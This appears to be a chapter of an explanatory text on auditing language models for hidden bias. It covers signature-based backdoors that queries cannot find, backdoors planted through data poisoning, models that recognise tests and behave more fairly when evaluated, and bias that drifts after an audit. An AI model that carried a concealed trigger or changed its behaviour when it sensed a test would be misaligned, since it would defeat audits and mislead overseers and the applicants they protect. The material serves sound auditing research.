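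The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. It therefore takes about 30,000 random queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a detail that appears in one application in 10,000. A vendor that screens two million applications a year would see that detail about 200 times.

A test can include the detail without revealing its effect. A test with 24,024 random pairs, the number Gao, Jiang and Yan used, would have a 91 percent chance of including the detail, but on average only two or three pairs would contain it. Each of their models produced hundreds or thousands of discordant pairs, so two or three more would not stand out.

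If the tester can guess the detail that triggers the bias, they can put it in every application, and its rarity no longer matters. Otherwise, the tester can at least find out how rare a trigger the test would catch by planting one at a known rate, much as Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size to check their analysis.

### Backdoors that queries cannot find

Someone who controls a model's training can make a trigger far rarer than any natural detail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on past applications and finds it accurate, but the company has added a hidden backdoor that would let it sell approvals. Anyone with a secret key can turn a refusal into an approval by changing the application very slightly,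 perhaps only in the last digits of the amount requested.

The construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone can check that it matches the message. The backdoored model checks whether small details of an application form a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the model reverses its decision. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original model.

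In general terms, the theorem states that a dishonest trainer can put such a backdoor into any model, and that no efficient tester using queries alone can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, even if the tester can query both. The theorem assumes that the tester has limited computing power and that nobody can forge signatures efficiently, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. For instance, if a random application carried a valid signature with probability $p = 1/2^{128}$, a tester would need about $3/p$, or $10^{39}$, random queries to be likely to find one.

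Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for two simple kinds of model, the trainer can hide a backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The trainer does this by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. This stronger result assumes that certain other mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it does not cover large language models.

These theorems matter less for ordinary bias than for fraud. The backdoor stays hidden because almost no genuine application triggers it. A bias against women cannot be hidden this way, because many genuine applicants are women. A developer who is unaware of a bias also has not used cryptography to hide it. But the first theorem means that no set of queries can prove that a model does not secretly favour anyone.

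Some backdoors are easier to reconstruct. In data poisoning, an attacker adds training examples that teach the model to react to a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the secret rule enters training only through the labels on those examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule by running the same training procedure. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the model to learn. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

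Kaneko's result does not contradict the earlier theorems, which concern backdoors inserted through the random numbers or the weights. It also does little to help someone with only black-box access, who has neither the weights nor examples that trigger the backdoor.

A customer can reduce the risk without finding the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure. This takes a lot of resources, and it is much harder when the company also designs the training. The bank could also add a little random noise to each application before the model scores it, which may destroy the signature. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the backdoor's changes can be. Training the returned model a little further is unreliable because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

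### When an input looks like a test

Test recognition, also called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell that an input is a test. If a model treats people more fairly when it recognises a test, the test will understate its bias. A dishonest owner can produce the same effect by adding a separate component that detects test queries, like the one that can fool LIME and SHAP.

Even without such recognition, the wording of a test can change the result. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open-weight models prompts about people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache, and measured which pronouns the models were more likely to use. They varied whether the prompt contained an instruction, as tests usually do, and whether it mentioned gender. In one version, the model completed a sentence about the first word that comes to mind.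 In another, it had to name the "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind.

For two wordings with pronoun probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$, the difference is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left|P_1(g) - P_2(g)\right|,$$

where $g$ runs over "he", "she" and "they". Suppose a model's probabilities for the three are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under one wording and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 under the other. Then $D$ is 0.3. For most of the six models, the average was around 0.5, halfway between no change and a complete change. Test-like wording made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, and its effect on "she" varied between models.

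Gao and Kreiss also repeated two published tests of gender bias, then reworded the prompts to make gender more prominent. The bias scores shifted significantly and in some cases reversed.

The researchers do not conclude that the models knew they were being tested. A simpler explanation is that the training text contained many bias tests and discussions of gender, in which neutral pronouns are more common than elsewhere, and that the models reproduce this pattern when a prompt resembles such text. Even more simply, part of the shift may occur because a prompt that asks for a gendered pronoun is a different question from one that asks for any word. A different answer therefore need not mean that the model has changed its behaviour for a test.

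Leading models can often identify tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). It measured success by the AUC, here the probability that a model gives a random test a higher score than a random real conversation. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 0.83. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best, so later models may do better.

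These figures probably overstate how often a model would recognise a bias test in practice. The researchers asked the models directly and chose the questions that worked best for each one. Many of the tests were ones that developers report when they release a model, and these may be easier to spot than a single job application. The models also reacted to which model had written the real conversations, and this explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores.

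Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed models' behaviour on safety tests by altering the internal activity linked to recognising a test. In the *Value Leakage* experiments, a sentence stating that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias in almost every model.

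A tester can make the model less likely to recognize a test by starting from real applications and using the employer's own prompt. The tester can also vary the wording and report the full range of results, as Gao and Kreiss recommend. A separate model can then be asked to sort the test applications from real ones. If its AUC is close to 0.5, meaning it does little better than chance, test recognition is an unlikely explanation for a finding of no bias.

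### Models that change after the audit

New York's bias audits can serve as evidence for a year, but a provider may change or withdraw a language model within that time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same paired test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in total. Models from five providers acted as investors and decided whether to fund a start-up and how much to invest. In the main comparison, the business pitch stayed the same and only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. Combining 36 names with six universities gave 216 founders, and each model judged each founder 25 times.

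Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. The prompts were identical, character for character. The table shows some of the effects on the amount invested, in standard deviations.

| Founder's attribute | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
| Female | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
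| French name, compared with White American | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Across all nine effects that Facchini measured, a change this large between the first two rounds would arise by chance about one time in 200. An auditor who relied on the 2025 results would have warned an investment fund about a preference for French names that had apparently disappeared.

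The evidence for this change comes from one model, with 5,400 requests in each round. No single effect changed significantly in an analysis that corrected for nine tests and allowed for differences between individual names. The 2025 records do not show which model answered, so the change could have come from an unannounced replacement of the model or a new way of running the same one. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can affect outputs.

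Models may be more stable over shorter periods. GPT-4.1 showed no detectable change in the five weeks between the last two rounds. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged the same complaints again, and 97.2 percent of its answers matched those from 19 October, with no sign of drift. But Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, while the model's name stayed the same. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so the increase could be ordinary variation between runs.

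A model's successor may have the same bias in another form. Every model in every round favoured founders from elite universities, a preference that may be reasonable and is not illegal discrimination. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders at a rate 7 percentage points higher than other founders, and gave those it funded about 30,000 euros more. In its successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points but the gap in amounts fell to about 9,000 euros, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

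Customers may get little warning before a model is changed or retired. Facchini found that providers promise at most six months' notice before they retire a generally available model, that some promise none, and that no contract guarantees a stable model. In the two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in a list of updates on its website, but the model's responses did not show it.

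An employer can reduce the problem by choosing a fixed version of the model where one exists and recording which version answers each request. It should then audit the model again when it learns of a change. An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides when the model changes.

Detecting a change in bias takes more data than measuring the bias once. If two separate audits each measure a gap to within 1 percentage point, the difference between them is uncertain by $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4$ points. Using the same applications both times reduces this uncertainty, for the same reason that pairing does. The auditor should also add some new applications, in case the provider has adjusted the model to do well on the old ones.

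### Associations that do not reach the decision

White-box access allows a different kind of test, because a researcher can measure how a model represents a person before it decides anything. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, did this with three small open-weight models. They recorded the internal activity produced by sentences from an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and from a novice. If $\bar{h}_{+}$ and $\bar{h}_{-}$ are the averages for the two sets, the direction that represents expertise is

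$$e = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}.$$

A new prompt with internal activity $h$ has an expertise score of

$$E = \frac{h \cdot e}{\lVert e \rVert},$$

which measures how far the activity points in that direction.

The direction affects what the models do. Adding it to Gemma-2-2B's internal activity raised the share of job candidates the model accepted from 50 to 75 percent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 25 percent. The expertise score also changed when only the user's stated race or income changed. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to users who called themselves White or Black than to those who called themselves Hispanic or Asian, while Gemma-2-9B gave higher scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users.

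These differences mostly did not appear in the outputs. The reading level of the models' answers varied with the user's income but hardly with race or sex. In a hiring test with names that signalled race and sex, Fuentes and Mueller found no significant difference in acceptance rates.

The hiring test may have been too weak to detect a gap. It used 111 résumés. If each supplied one pair and 5 percent of the pairs were discordant, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect would be about 6 percentage points. Llama-3-8B also accepted 95 percent of candidates, which leaves little room for a gap. The candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so the score may not measure what determines its hiring decisions.

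*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) measured the effect on decisions directly. It tested small models on criminal verdicts, credit, university admissions and medical diagnosis. Its method for testing the effect of sex in the credit task has four steps.

1. Use texts with masculine and feminine content to find the direction in the model's internal activity that represents gender.
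2. Give the model a loan application that does not state the applicant's sex, and remove any signal that already lies along that direction.
3. Add the direction back at different strengths, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), and record the model's output each time.
4. Fit a straight line to the outputs. Its slope measures how much the decision depends on the model's representation of gender.

The table compares this slope with ordinary paired tests on the same 1,000 credit applications. A negative figure means the model gave women a lower probability of being a bad credit risk.

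| Model | Sex stated | Names given to only one sex | Slope from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

A tester who changed only the stated sex would have found almost no bias in Llama-3.1-8B and the wrong direction in Fin-Llama3-8B. Steering indicated an effect in favour of women in both, and strongly gendered names then revealed much of it using queries alone. So the bias was never beyond the reach of a black-box test, but the obvious test missed it. (The figures in the last two columns are only roughly comparable, because the slope depends on how the researchers scaled the steering. Names can also suggest an applicant's age or background.)

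Steering does not always find bias. On admissions and medical diagnosis, both methods mostly showed gaps below 1 percentage point. But the result can depend on the texts used to define the direction. For the legal model Saul-7B, a direction based on dialect gave a slope of about 20 points towards convicting Black defendants, while one based on texts about racial identity gave less than 5. Cyberey and colleagues suggest this is because the two directions came from different layers of the model. The slope shows how the output would change if the model's representation of a person shifted by a given amount, but real applications may never shift it that far.

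### When an internal test finds nothing

Researchers also look for bias with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute such as sex from a model's internal activity. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows that a probe's success depends heavily on the text it is used on. A probe may separate "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor" perfectly, yet do little better than chance on realistic text from the same model, where most sentences do not mention anyone's sex.

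Let $\alpha$ be the share of texts that carry a clear marker of sex. Given one text from each group, a good probe ranks them correctly if at least one has a marker, and has to guess if neither does. Its AUC is therefore about

$$1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}.$$

The limit on a classifier's score is 1 when every text has a marker and about 0.75 when 30 percent do. According to Hai and Li's proof, more complex classifiers face the same limit under their model's assumptions. In a test on only 100 texts, at least about 16 need markers to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the information at the usual threshold. Below that, Hai and Li recommend calling the audit "underpowered" instead of calling the model unbiased. They checked their theory on six open-weight models, most of them older and all fairly small.

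A successful probe can mislead too. A model has to distinguish "he" from "she" to write grammatical English, so a perfect score at telling them apart does not show that the model uses the difference when it evaluates a doctor.

### Whether an unexpressed association is a bias

Fuentes and Mueller count it as bias if an irrelevant trait affects how a model internally represents a person's ability, whether or not the output changes. The case for their view is that an association the original tests did not trigger could still affect decisions later, for example after an employer changes the prompt or trains the model further. In the credit tests, switching from stated sex to names was enough to expose such an association.

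The argument against the broader definition is that an association with no effect on decisions harms nobody. A rejected applicant who sues over disparate impact has to show a gap in outcomes, not in a model's internal scores. The broader definition could also label models as biased for containing harmless information. A model that helps a historian may need to store the fact that most doctors in 1950 were men, and that fact can show up in its internal activity even if the model never uses it to judge a job applicant.

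If hidden bias means a systematic effect on outputs, an association that never changes any output is not hidden bias. But a tester can observe only that the association did not change the outputs in a particular test. It therefore makes sense to treat the association as a lead and design paired tests that might reveal an effect, using borderline applications, stronger cues and the employer's actual prompt. A developer can also act on the association directly, as Karvonen and Marks did when they altered their models' internal representations of race and sex to reduce hiring gaps.

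### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are too weak for a rigorous audit. The backdoor theorem supports this claim by showing that no feasible number of queries can rule out deliberate concealment. The credit results also support it, because steering pointed to effects that the most obvious paired test had missed. An auditor with access to the weights can also search more efficiently for rare triggers.

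Cen and Alur accept query access as a minimum because queries test the system in use. An applicant's result depends on the employer's prompt, settings and filters as well as on the model, and inspecting the model's parameters (weights) reveals nothing about the other three. Other testers can also repeat a query experiment, as long as the same version remains available. White-box methods have a shorter track record. Fuentes and Mueller, Cyberey and colleagues, and Hai and Li all used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even full access can fail to expose some backdoors.

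Much of the disagreement is about what an audit should establish. Queries can show, within a known margin of error, whether a system disadvantages women who apply for a particular job, but they cannot show that a model is free of hidden bias in every use. Auditors with access to the weights can test that broader claim more easily, but they still cannot prove it.

Several arrangements offer more than plain queries without handing over the weights.

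| Arrangement | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Each response identifies the model version | Showing when an audit is out of date | Changes that the provider does not label |
| The provider keeps the audited version available | Repeating a test and comparing it with the current model | Whether customers use that version |
| The employer reruns a random sample of real applications with one detail changed | Avoiding inputs that look like tests | Rare triggers; whether the employer runs the test honestly |
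| The auditor's software runs on the developer's computers and returns only agreed results | Steering and searches for triggers, without copying the weights | Whether the developer supplied the model that customers use |

The last arrangement comes closest to full white-box access. Developers may object that an auditor could leak their weights, and Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards against this. To check that the developer has supplied the right model, the auditor can send the same inputs to that model and to the public service and compare the answers. By the $3/p$ rule, if 3,000 random inputs all produce matching answers from both, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the two differ on fewer than one input in 1,000. This works only if the randomness setting is at zero and both systems use the same prompt. Even then, a language model's answers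 may vary slightly between computers.
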